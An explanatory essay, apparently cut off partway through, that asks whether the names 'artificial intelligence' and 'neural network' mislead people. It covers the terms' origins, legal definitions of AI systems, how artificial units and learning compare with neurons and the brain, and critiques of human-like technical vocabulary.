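# Is "intelligence" a misleading word for AI, and can cognitive science supply a better definition?

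## Where do the names "artificial intelligence" and "neural network" come from, and what do they cover?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a field of computer science in which researchers try to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. In everyday speech, the term also means the machines themselves. The name dates from 1955, when four American researchers applied for money to hold a summer workshop. "Neural network", the name of the technique behind most of today's AI systems, comes from work in the 1940s and early 1950s that treated brain cells as switches.

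Critics say both names mislead people about what the machines are and do. Others reply that the names are ordinary technical terms, or that they have become accurate. Making much progress in this dispute requires some account of what intelligence is. Psychologists are an obvious source, since they have measured intelligence in people for more than a century.

### What the machines are

In an ordinary computer program, a person writes the rules that the machine follows. In machine learning, the person writes a procedure that extracts patterns from examples, and the machine applies those patterns to new cases. The standard example is a spam filter, which appears in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). People first label a set of e-mails as spam or not spam. The procedure adjusts the filter until its answers match the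 labels, and the filter can then sort unlabelled messages.

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. Each unit turns the numbers it receives into a single number and passes that on. Training adjusts the weights automatically, a little at a time, to bring the network's output closer to the desired one. Engineers arrange the units in layers and call the use of many layers deep learning.

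A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers have the network predict the next word or piece of a word throughout a very large body of writing, and adjust its weights to reduce the error. This needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the right answer. Developers then usually train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the network produces an attempt, a scoring procedure rates it, and the weights shift to make highly rated attempts more likely. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands or opening web pages, and returns the results to it so that it can carry out a task over many steps.

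Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions with an answer key. It is good practice to test a system on material that its developers did not use to build it, since a system built using the answers can score well without being able to do anything new. Even then, the score measures performance only on those tasks, and any claim about a general ability goes beyond it.

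### Choosing a name in 1955

In 1952, John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, began collecting papers for a book called *Automata Studies*. An automaton is an abstract machine that passes from one state to another by fixed rules. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that Shannon wanted a modest title so as not to seem arrogant, which ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. Given that title, most contributors wrote about automata. Only one or two of the papers had anything to do with McCarthy's main interest, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *John McCarthy* (2024). When McCarthy, by then a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, named the summer project, he wanted to state its aim openly and "nail the flag to the mast".

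Twenty years after writing this, McCarthy explained the name more casually in an interview, the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), saying "I had to call it something". He gave the two accounts from memory, three and five decades after the event. In both, he had a vague feeling that he had come across the phrase before, but nobody has traced an earlier source.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had introduced the name "cybernetics" in 1948 for the science of communication and control in animals and machines, and its followers were already discussing how brains resemble computers and how machines might learn. In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays about the field, McCarthy wrote that one reason he invented the term "artificial intelligence" was to escape association with cybernetics. He thought the cyberneticists' concentration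 on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him.

The linguist Emily Bender, among others, says the name was a marketing term from the start. *Conjoined Twins*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, likewise describes AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support for it. McCarthy's recollections partly support this view. He recalled wanting a bolder name and distance from a rival, and he credited the name with the warm reception he and Marvin Minsky got when they asked for a laboratory in 1958. But a name chosen for its appeal can still be accurate, so the motive is weak evidence that the term misleads.

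Some participants in the Dartmouth summer project disliked the name "artificial intelligence" from the start, finding it "too flashy" or even "phony", as Sanguinetti recounts in *Why the Term 'Artificial Intelligence' Is Misleading*. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who arrived at Dartmouth with a working program for proving theorems in logic, kept calling their own work "complex information processing" for some years.

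### What the proposal claimed

The document itself is short. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for two months and ten men. The colleagues were Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, who directed information research at IBM. They proposed to work from a conjecture: that researchers could in principle describe learning, and everything else that belongs to intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to "simulate" it. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The list of topics ran to seven:

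- automatic computers
- programming a computer to use a language
- "neuron nets"
- the theory of the size of a calculation
- self-improvement
- abstractions
- randomness and creativity

The four men did not define intelligence. They offered the conjecture as a starting point for research and did not claim that any existing machine was intelligent. McCarthy later rejected the reading, suggested by the word "simulate", that human thought was the pattern to copy. In the review, he wrote that the proposers had considered human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks, and that AI began as a branch of computer science, not psychology. When the interviewer in 2007 spoke of using computers to imitate intelligence, McCarthy objected to the verb. He described intelligence as the ability to do certain things, whether the one doing them was "human, or a Martian, or a mechanism". Newell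 and Simon, however, did study human behaviour. The people who worked under the name therefore disagreed from the beginning about whether it implied any likeness to human minds.

### Where "neural" comes from

The biological vocabulary is older than the Dartmouth proposal. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that neurons, the signalling cells of the brain, work as two-state switches and so can carry out the operations of formal logic. The mathematician John von Neumann used this idea in his 1945 description of the modern computer's design, the first of its kind. Haigh recounts that von Neumann called the computer's logic elements "neurons", its main parts "organs" and its store "memory". Engineers soon replaced "neurons" with "gates" but kept "memory", which now seems ordinary.

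At Dartmouth, "neural" was still close to its biological meaning, because the people working on neuron nets were trying to model the brain. The proposal's item on neuron nets was about how a set of "(hypothetical) neurons" could be arranged to form concepts. Minsky had written a doctoral thesis called "Neural Nets and the Brain Model Problem" and built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets. Rochester had simulated nerve nets on computers to test theories in neurophysiology.

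For some decades afterwards, "artificial intelligence" and "neural network" stood for rival lines of work. The leading AI laboratories of the 1960s turned to symbolic methods, in which a program manipulates encoded facts and rules. Newell later recalled that those who kept to brain-like systems ended up in departments of electrical engineering. Minsky himself co-wrote a book on the limits of a simple neural network. Today, in Haigh's judgement, "AI" refers almost exclusively to neural networks trained on large collections of data, so an older argument about whether "AI" is intelligent may be about a different kind of machine.

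### How much "AI" covers

In technical and legal use, the term still covers far more than that. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists programs that predict the shape of a protein, choose moves in chess or Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of the same face, or produce text and images. Most of these are separate systems built for different purposes, although a single LLM can now do several of these jobs, including translation.

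People also stop calling techniques AI as they become familiar. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, gives the example of software that reads printed characters, which most people once counted as AI but no longer do, even though it uses textbook AI methods. Programs on ordinary phones can now beat chess grandmasters, and Haigh observes that people responded by agreeing that chess does not need intelligence after all. If "AI" means whatever computers cannot yet do by conventional means, each success removes a task from the field.

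According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, the organisation's members chose from the outset to define "AI system" rather than "AI", because a system is a more tangible subject for policy. They began the work in 2018 and approved a revised definition in November 2023, which the OECD (2024) set out in an explanatory memorandum. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. AI systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after release.

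The European Union's AI Act, its main law on the subject, has almost the same definition. Lawmakers left it unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Commission divides the definition into seven elements. An AI system must have some degree of autonomy, but adaptiveness is optional because the Act's wording is only that a system "may" adapt. The capability to infer is the element that separates AI from other software.

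Neither definition uses the word "intelligence" except in the term being defined. Both rely instead on the verb "infer", which also comes from talk about human reasoning. The Commission reads "infer" broadly, to cover both a trained system producing an output and the earlier stage at which developers derive a model from data. The definition excludes spreadsheets and sales charts but includes spam filters, as well as expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that human specialists have supplied.

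Chess programs show how hard it is to separate AI from other software. The Commission says that a chess program using minimax, which looks ahead through possible moves and assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply, may fall outside the definition. McCarthy recalled that the first chess programs, which were among the early achievements of AI, used minimax. The OECD, which has nearly the same definition, treats IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as symbolic AI that performs complex reasoning. The Commission's guidance also uses the word that the legislators avoided, when it contrasts certain excluded systems with ones that adjust their decision-making models "in an intelligent way". The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

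These definitions show that a regulator can define a class of machines without deciding what intelligence is. They are of little use for comparing the machines, because a spam filter and an LLM agent both qualify and the wording doesn't distinguish degrees of intelligence. The Act comes closer to the idea of intelligence in its separate definition of a "general-purpose AI model", reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Such a model, of which LLMs are the obvious example, displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

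The breadth of the term "artificial intelligence" also makes it hard to replace. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested "applied statistics", and Stefano Quintarelli coined the acronym SALAMI, for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences". The philosopher of technology David Gunkel objects that such names fit recent machine learning but leave out symbolic systems, and he would go back to "cybernetics".

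### How a name can mislead

People who call these names misleading are making different complaints, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The following sections test each one.

"Neural network" is an inaccurate name if the units have nothing important in common with neurons, and "artificial intelligence" is an inaccurate name for a system that has no intelligence. "Artificial intelligence" can still be a fitting name for the research field, since a field can be named after a goal that nobody has reached yet. Sanguinetti notes that in 1955 the term stood for a promise. Whether the term fits an actual system depends on how intelligence is defined. By McCarthy's 2007 standard, a program that can do the right things is intelligent whatever goes on inside it, but someone who thinks intelligence requires a particular kind of inner process can deny that the same program is intelligent.

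A name that is harmless among specialists can still lead other people to false conclusions. Computer "memory" seems to do no such harm. But Sanguinetti suggests that if engineers had called aeroplanes "artificial birds", people would more easily have misunderstood how they fly, and might have argued about problems that aeronautics does not have. Whether "intelligence" is more like "memory" or more like "artificial birds" depends on what people believe, which can be studied through surveys and experiments but not through the history of the word. Even if a machine passed every reasonable test of intelligence, so that the name was accurate, the word might still lead people to credit it with feelings.

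A name may also be too vague to be true or false. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that "AI" picks out no single well-defined class of objects and that there are no agreed conditions for belonging to it, so a claim about one system may not hold for another. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) warns that a catch-all term leads people to treat a translation program and a conversational one as the same technology, with the same abilities, costs and faults. "Neural network" is much less vague, because engineers can say exactly which systems consist of units and weights. Critics often call the name "AI" both vague and false, but if it refers to nothing definite, it is hard to see what "intelligence" would be false of. Naming a particular system removes much of the vagueness, but whether that system is intelligent still has to be argued.

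## How much does a neural network have in common with a brain?

### From the 1943 unit to the modern one

The two-state unit that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943 switches on when the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. With two excitatory inputs, it computes "A and B" if the threshold is two and "A or B" if the threshold is one. A designer has to work out how to wire the units together, because the model has no learning rule.

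In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together, and this idea about learning inspired the first artificial neural networks in the late 1950s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* (2021). The best known was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958. It multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. A training procedure changes the weights when its output is wrong.

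Units in current networks work in almost the same way:

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Each xᵢ is an input and each wᵢ is its weight. The bias b is a constant that makes the unit easier or harder to activate, and f is a simple function that produces the output y. A common choice of f leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

A unit might have weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3 and a bias of −0.5. If the inputs are 1, 0.5 and 2, the weighted inputs are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. Adding the bias gives 0.7, which is the output. If the second input rises to 3, the total falls to −0.3 and the output is zero.

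Without the bend in f at zero, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Even with the bend, one unit of this kind cannot compute "exclusive or", which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on, but a small network with two layers can.

### What a nerve cell does

A neuron in the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, receives signals through about 10,000 connections called synapses, most of them on its branching dendrites. The cell sends out spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly constant size, along a fibre called the axon. Both the number of spikes and their timing can carry information. The standard artificial unit instead outputs a single number, which researchers sometimes interpret as a firing rate.

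The formula also treats the inputs as if they all arrived at one point. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* explains that in a real cell, a signal from the far end of a branch arrives later and weaker than one from nearby, and a branch can produce its own spike. Inputs that are far apart in place and time usually just add up. Inputs that arrive within milliseconds and micrometres of each other can set off a dendritic spike, according to *Local processors*, a review of research on dendrites. The same number of inputs can therefore have different effects depending on where and when they arrive. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes recordings showing that calcium channels in some dendrites let a single branch solve "exclusive or".

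Another difference is that dopamine and similar substances spread to large groups of neurons and affect how they respond and learn. Nothing in the formula corresponds to this. Biological neurons also tend to either excite or inhibit all the cells they connect to. Artificial units usually don't have this constraint, as *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out, so a single unit can have both positive and negative weights.

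*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes an attempt to measure the gap between artificial and biological neurons, which Beniaguev first published in 2021 with Idan Segev and Michael London. They fed random input to a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex for more than 200 hours of simulated time. They then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated neuron's spikes to the millisecond. The networks that met their standard of accuracy had between five and eight layers. The first to succeed had seven layers with 128 channels each, and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input.

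To find the source of the difficulty, the three researchers removed the cell's NMDA receptors, whose response to a signal depends on the voltage that neighbouring synapses produce. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) could then imitate the cell. For a textbook model of a neuron with no dendrites, a single hidden unit was enough. The complexity therefore came mostly from how these receptors interact along the dendrites.

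The figure of five to eight layers is less firm than the contrast between the three cases, because it depends on the accuracy the researchers demanded. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the researchers' networks already performed close to their best with four layers. Poirazi and Mel used just two layers in 2003, but they predicted only the average firing rate. All these studies imitated simulated cells. They also measured how hard a cell is to copy with artificial units, and a cell may not use all the complexity that makes it hard to copy. Still, the experiment is good evidence against equating one unit with one neuron, and if the comparison works at all, a cortical neuron is more like a small network.

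### Learning by backpropagation

When a network with many layers gives a wrong answer, the training procedure has to work out which weights to change. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986, does this in two phases. In the forward phase, the network turns an input into an output, and the program measures the error. In the backward phase, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, working from the last layer to the first. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

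Suppose the unit in the example above is the output unit and should have produced 1 instead of 0.7. If the error is half the squared difference between the output and the target, each weight changes by the shortfall times its input times a small constant called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights rise by 0.03, 0.015 and 0.06, and the bias by 0.03. The same inputs now give 0.8875, which is closer to the target.

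A unit in an earlier layer has no target of its own, so the program derives its error from the units that it feeds:

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ

δⱼ is the error assigned to unit j, zⱼ is the unit's total input, and f′ is the slope of f at that total. Each δₖ is the error of a later unit k, and wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection from j to k.

Francis Crick, who turned to neuroscience after helping to discover the structure of DNA, was an early critic. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he called most of these networks "unrealistic in important respects" and thought it unlikely that the brain uses backpropagation. According to *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019), one of his reasons was that the error would have to travel rapidly backwards along axons.

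The equation shows another difficulty, which neuroscientists call the weight transport problem. To calculate the error of unit j, the program uses the weights wⱼₖ, which in a brain would be the strengths of synapses on other cells. A neuron receives other neurons' output but has no known way to read the strengths of their synapses. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, adds that backpropagation separates learning from use in a way that is unlikely in a brain. Developers of LLMs separate the two on a larger scale, normally training a model first and then keeping its weights fixed while people use it.

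Researchers have since found several ways around these objections. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even if the errors travel back through fixed random weights, because the forward weights gradually align with them. This removes the need to copy weights, but on large problems the method needs much more data than backpropagation. In 2017 Yoshua Bengio's team proposed a network that settles into a stable state, is nudged towards the right answer and settles again. The difference between the two states is used to adjust the weights, and each unit responds only to its neighbours. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and adjusts its own activity when the prediction is wrong. This can closely approximate the weight changes of backpropagation, though it takes several rounds of adjustment for each input.

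Other proposals use the shape of pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, which have two separate sets of dendrites. One set could receive ordinary input while the other receives error signals. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, argue that some earlier models of this kind relied on implausibly exact copying between cells and failed with more than two brain areas. Their simulation uses separate neurons to carry the errors, runs without distinct phases and approximates backpropagation across many areas. It shows that a cortex could work this way and makes predictions that experimenters can test.

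Quanta Magazine reported in 2021 that there was still no concrete evidence of such mechanisms in living brains. An experiment on mice has since provided some, and MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported its publication in Nature in February 2026. The preprint, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), describes how the researchers connected two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse to a pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The researchers therefore knew which cells had to become relatively more active for the mouse to succeed.

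As the error shrank, signals in the dendrites of the helpful neurons grew stronger relative to the cell body, while those in the other group grew weaker. When the error increased, the pattern reversed. All six mice showed this, and disrupting the signals impaired learning. A uniform dopamine broadcast would not explain why the signals in the two groups changed in opposite directions. The result weakens the old assumption that the brain cannot send individual neurons their own corrections. It does not establish that the brain uses backpropagation, because the signals followed changes in the error, not the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also leave open how far the signals drive changes in synapses.

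The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* goes further and calls the case that the cortex learns by error backpropagation nearly open-and-shut, since no other method has proved powerful enough. That is a reason to look for something similar in the brain, but evolution may have found a method that engineers have not. Crick's objection still holds against the claim that the brain uses the same algorithm developers run on computers, but it is much weaker against the claim that the brain uses errors in a similar way.

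### Parts of an LLM that do not come from the brain

Most LLMs are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Some layers consist of ordinary units like the one above. In the attention layers, the model scores each token against the earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in those proportions. In "The cup fell because it was wet", for instance, the position of "it" might take most of its information from "cup".

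Engineers did not copy attention from a circuit in the brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, describe transformers as designed for graphics processors, chips that carry out many calculations at once. An attention layer has direct access to every earlier token within the model's length limit, whereas someone listening to a story has to rely on memory. That access requires comparing tokens with one another, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

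The term "attention" suggests a closer parallel between language models and people than anyone has found. Both select some information over the rest, but people do it through changing activity in neural circuits and chemical modulation. The review *Linguistics and human brain* says that researchers have established no structural correspondence between the two mechanisms. It also notes that people learn language through several senses and by interacting with others, whereas these models learn from text.

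### The case for the word

Some neural networks deserve the name much more than others. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the visual field, and others that respond to an edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima published a pattern-recognition network that alternated layers based on these two types of cell. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, use the same basic design. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image and pool the results, so they can detect a feature wherever it appears. This exact sharing of weights is an engineering shortcut, since separate brain cells do not share synapses.

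Networks can also resemble brains in ways that nobody designed. In 2013 and 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much like neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. A network trained only to classify objects predicted the neurons' responses better than one trained directly on the recordings. Similar results followed for other senses. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that networks trained to recognise speech predicted neural activity in squirrel monkeys, and at some recording sites accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could explain.

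Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) calculated such a score in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains listened to a 30-minute podcast, and the researchers gave the same words to GPT-2 XL, an LLM from 2019. For each word, they compressed the activity of one layer of the model to 50 numbers. They fitted a linear equation on nine-tenths of the words to predict the signal at one electrode from these numbers, and tested it on the remaining tenth. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual signal. They repeated this for every layer and electrode, and at many moments before and after each word.

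In a frontal region important for language, early layers of the model best predicted activity near the start of a word, and deeper layers best predicted later activity. The correlation between a layer's depth and the time of the activity it best predicted was 0.85 for words that the model had guessed correctly. The researchers obtained a similar result with Llama 2, a newer LLM, but found no clear ordering in an area close to the early auditory cortex. The finding suggests that the model and the brain process language in a comparable sequence, though they could do so by different means.

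Another common method is representational similarity analysis. Researchers show the same images to a network and an animal, then measure how differently each system responds to the two images in every pair. The score is high if the pairs that produce similar activity in the brain are also the ones that produce similar activity in the network.

### Why a high score can mislead

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that good prediction does not show that a network works like human vision. They compare this to a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the position of a mechanical clock's hands although the two have different mechanisms. They also describe an experiment in which researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, in positions that gave away the object's category, and networks learned to classify the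 pictures by the patches. With certain placements, these networks matched the similarity patterns in monkey cortex as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did, although they clearly did not identify objects the way people do.

Bowers and colleagues have other reasons for doubt. Networks with very different designs get similar scores, and even untrained ones can do fairly well. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to primate vision, the inferotemporal score was based on data from only three monkeys at the time. Many networks also identify objects by texture, while people rely mainly on shape. Most people see a cat in a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, but these networks label it an elephant. The critics want researchers to change one feature of an image at a time and check whether people and networks respond alike.

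In a reply, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend deep networks as a general framework for modelling the mind, which researchers can extend to cover particular findings. This flexibility is a good reason to keep using them in psychology, but a model can be useful for research even if it works differently from what it models.

In vision, the link between a network's ability and its likeness to the brain has since weakened. Linsley and colleagues examined hundreds of networks and found that those better at recognizing objects were once also better at predicting the responses of neurons in monkeys. On the Brain-Score benchmark, this held up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where the best networks explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. Above 70%, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. One explanation is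 that they rely more on backgrounds and textures. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts of a picture that people find informative, the networks matched the brain better. Artificial units therefore don't guarantee a resemblance to the brain, which depends on what the network has learned.

For language, the evidence is more divided. An influential study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL explained all the explainable variation in one set of brain recordings. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) re-examined that study's three data sets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. The original method put sentences from the same passage into both the training and the test material. This made prediction too easy, because brain signals recorded close together in time resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with language.

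Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained no language and represented only which items were close together in time. It predicted the brain recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they tested both models on whole passages kept out of training, the simple model's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed well above zero. On these passages, simple features such as a word's position and the rate of words still did about as well as trained LLMs, and they fully explained the scores of untrained ones. The study is strong evidence against some famous claims that LLMs resemble the brain. However, Hadidi and colleagues say that many other studies avoid these errors, and they did not re-examine the podcast recordings of Goldstein and colleagues.

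In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained LLMs to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. On more than 200 language tasks, these models did substantially worse than closely matched models that predicted brain activity better. This suggests that some of what LLMs and brains share is useful for language. But recordings made while people process language contain information about the language itself, so the training may have removed information that any competent system would need, whatever its mechanism.

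### What one can infer from "neural"

A reader can reasonably infer from the name "neural network" that the technique began with ideas about nerve cells, that many connected units work together, and that the system learns by changing the strength of the connections. The internal activity of some networks also predicts part of what happens in a brain. That claim needs evidence for each particular network, and a result for GPT-2 XL may not hold for current LLMs, which are far larger and have had much more training of other kinds.

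A network with as many units as the brain has neurons would not match the brain, since the seven-layer network that imitated one simulated cell had 9.2 million adjustable values. Calling a system "neural" also doesn't show that it learns as a child does, that it has feelings, or that more capable systems are more like brains. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, advise treating words such as "learn" and "memorize" as terms of art, with technical definitions that "bear little resemblance to human mechanisms". This is sound advice for "neural" in a conversation about LLMs, but it understates how much the networks that scientists built to model vision resemble the brain.

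Critics can also infer too much from the differences, because neuroscience alone cannot settle whether intelligence requires brain-like workings.

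## Does the word "intelligence" give people false beliefs about these systems?

Computer scientists objected to their field's use of mental words long before LLMs existed. One objection is that calling a program intelligent is not evidence that it is. The other is that the name may lead readers to believe it is. This second objection is a psychological claim that only experiments can test, and researchers have run several since 2021.

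### Names in place of evidence

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) objected to programmers naming parts of their programs after mental abilities. A researcher might call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" or a data structure "GOAL". The program would run the same way under any other label, but people who read the code, including its author, may take the label as a sign that the program understands something. McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics" (a mnemonic is a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for).

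McDermott's remedy is for the researcher to rename the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it carries out some part of understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the passage at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). A spam filter would lose nothing by being renamed this way, because all it does is score messages by patterns it extracted from labelled examples.

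An LLM renamed G0034 would still translate, answer questions about a document it had never seen, and write programs that run. Counting these abilities as part of understanding doesn't depend on the name, and anyone who disagrees has to say what is missing. McDermott's test therefore removes the name from the evidence but provides no standard for judging the rest.

Some parts and processes of AI systems still have names that are wishful mnemonics, such as "attention" and "chain of thought". "Chain of thought" is the usual name for the intermediate text that many LLMs produce before an answer. This text may not faithfully describe how the model arrived at its answer, and Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the name has led even experts to overestimate the models. They would rather call the text "intermediate computations", according to a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphism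 in the age of Large Language Models*.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe the same problem in research papers. Their examples of "suggestive definitions" include techniques named "curiosity" and "fear", and a component named "thought vectors". Such a name suggests the everyday meaning without any argument that it applies. Once the name has a technical meaning, later authors will confuse some readers whether they keep it or replace it. Lipton and Steinhardt also object to the phrase "dermatologist-level" for a program that classified pictures of skin cancer. The program did well on test images that resembled its training images, whereas a dermatologist has to handle many kinds of situations and unexpected changes.

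The two critics accept some of this language, since a comparison with the mind can show where an idea came from. They say "artificial intelligence" might even suit an academic department, as the name of an aspiration. They object to using the term in a technical argument, such as an equation where "intelligence" is a single number. Whoever writes that equation assumes that intelligence can be measured on one scale, which needs its own evidence.

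Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks, which researchers often name after the skill they hope to test. The names of three widely cited ones include "question answering", "reading comprehension" and "language understanding". By 2021 the best programs had scored higher on all three than the people who took them, and one headline read "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Mitchell argues that the tests covered only narrow versions of these skills and that programs could often find the answers through statistical shortcuts. Lipton and Steinhardt cite an analysis of another reading-comprehension task, based on news articles, in which a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions and only 2% required several.

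A benchmark needs a name, and "reading comprehension" at least indicates to researchers what its makers meant to test. LLMs have also become much better at reading since 2021, so Mitchell's examples of what machines cannot do are out of date. The objection to the names still holds, because a high score on a test called "reasoning" is good evidence of reasoning only if the questions test it well.

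### One name for many technologies

Bender objects instead to how many different systems the name covers. People who think one thing predicts protein shapes, plays chess, translates and holds a conversation will naturally think it can learn almost anything. Bender calls this false impression part of the marketing pitch.

A broad name does not usually cause this mistake. "Medicine" covers thousands of unrelated substances, and people don't conclude that one drug treats every disease. "Intelligence" is riskier because of how people use it to describe each other. Someone who hears that a colleague plays excellent chess, speaks four languages and proves theorems will expect the colleague to be good at other things too. That expectation would be wrong if a separate program did each of these things.

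LLMs have weakened this argument, since a single LLM can do many of these jobs. But someone who infers from the word "intelligence" that a system can do many things would still be wrong about a protein predictor.

The argument is still strong for systems that don't work. Bender's list includes programs that supposedly identify criminals from photographs of their faces. Sellers can call these programs "AI", the same term used for a program that correctly predicts protein shapes, and a buyer may trust them because the protein program works. But any umbrella term, including "automation", would allow this.

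### The reply that specialists know what they mean

One view is that "intelligence" and "learning" are shorthand, and that people in the field know the limits of these words. Engineers likewise say "memory" without thinking that computers remember the way people do, and physicists have their own meaning for "work".

Rehak (2021), in *The Language Labyrinth*, accepts this for conversations among specialists, where such terms do no harm, but sees a problem when they reach people who do not know the technical meaning. Rehak gives the example of Deep Dream, image software that Google presented in 2015 with phrases such as "Inside an artificial brain". Journalists repeated the vocabulary, which then spread to management magazines and briefings for politicians. Another example is a Tesla driver in California who switched on "autopilot" in 2018, stopped watching the road and hit a parked police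 car. Rehak thinks that very few people would have expected the car to drive itself if Tesla had called the feature "assisted driving". That is plausible, but one crash cannot show how drivers would have behaved if the feature had had a different name.

Mitchell thinks that using human terms as shorthand can unconsciously affect how even specialists think about their own systems. She quotes the lead researcher on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, saying that it "thought it would win" only towards the end of a match. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic polysemy in AI discourse* that many terms, including "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent", have both a narrow technical meaning and a broad human one. A speaker can then benefit from the broad meaning and fall back on the narrow one when somebody objects.

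Rehak would also avoid "memory", because human remembering reconstructs events and does not retrieve exact copies. Yet the computer term seems to mislead hardly anyone, probably because people learn from using computers that a saved file comes back unchanged. Using an LLM doesn't correct the impression given by the word "intelligence" in the same way, because the answers often read as if an intelligent person had written them.

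This also suggests that the word may not be the main cause of people's beliefs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. People read understanding and empathy into its replies. Freire and colleagues compare such reactions to LLMs with seeing faces in clouds, and point out that people may have them even when they know they are talking to a computer. If conversation alone has this effect, changing the name will do little to change the beliefs of people who use the systems every day. It could matter more for those who only read about them.

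### Experiments on wording

Critics often state as fact that human-like language about AI misleads people. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie write that human-like descriptions promote misplaced trust and over-reliance. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, from the American think tank Brookings, links such language to a public misconception that AI systems have measurable intelligence comparable to that of humans. Researchers test claims like these by giving people descriptions that differ only in wording and comparing their responses.

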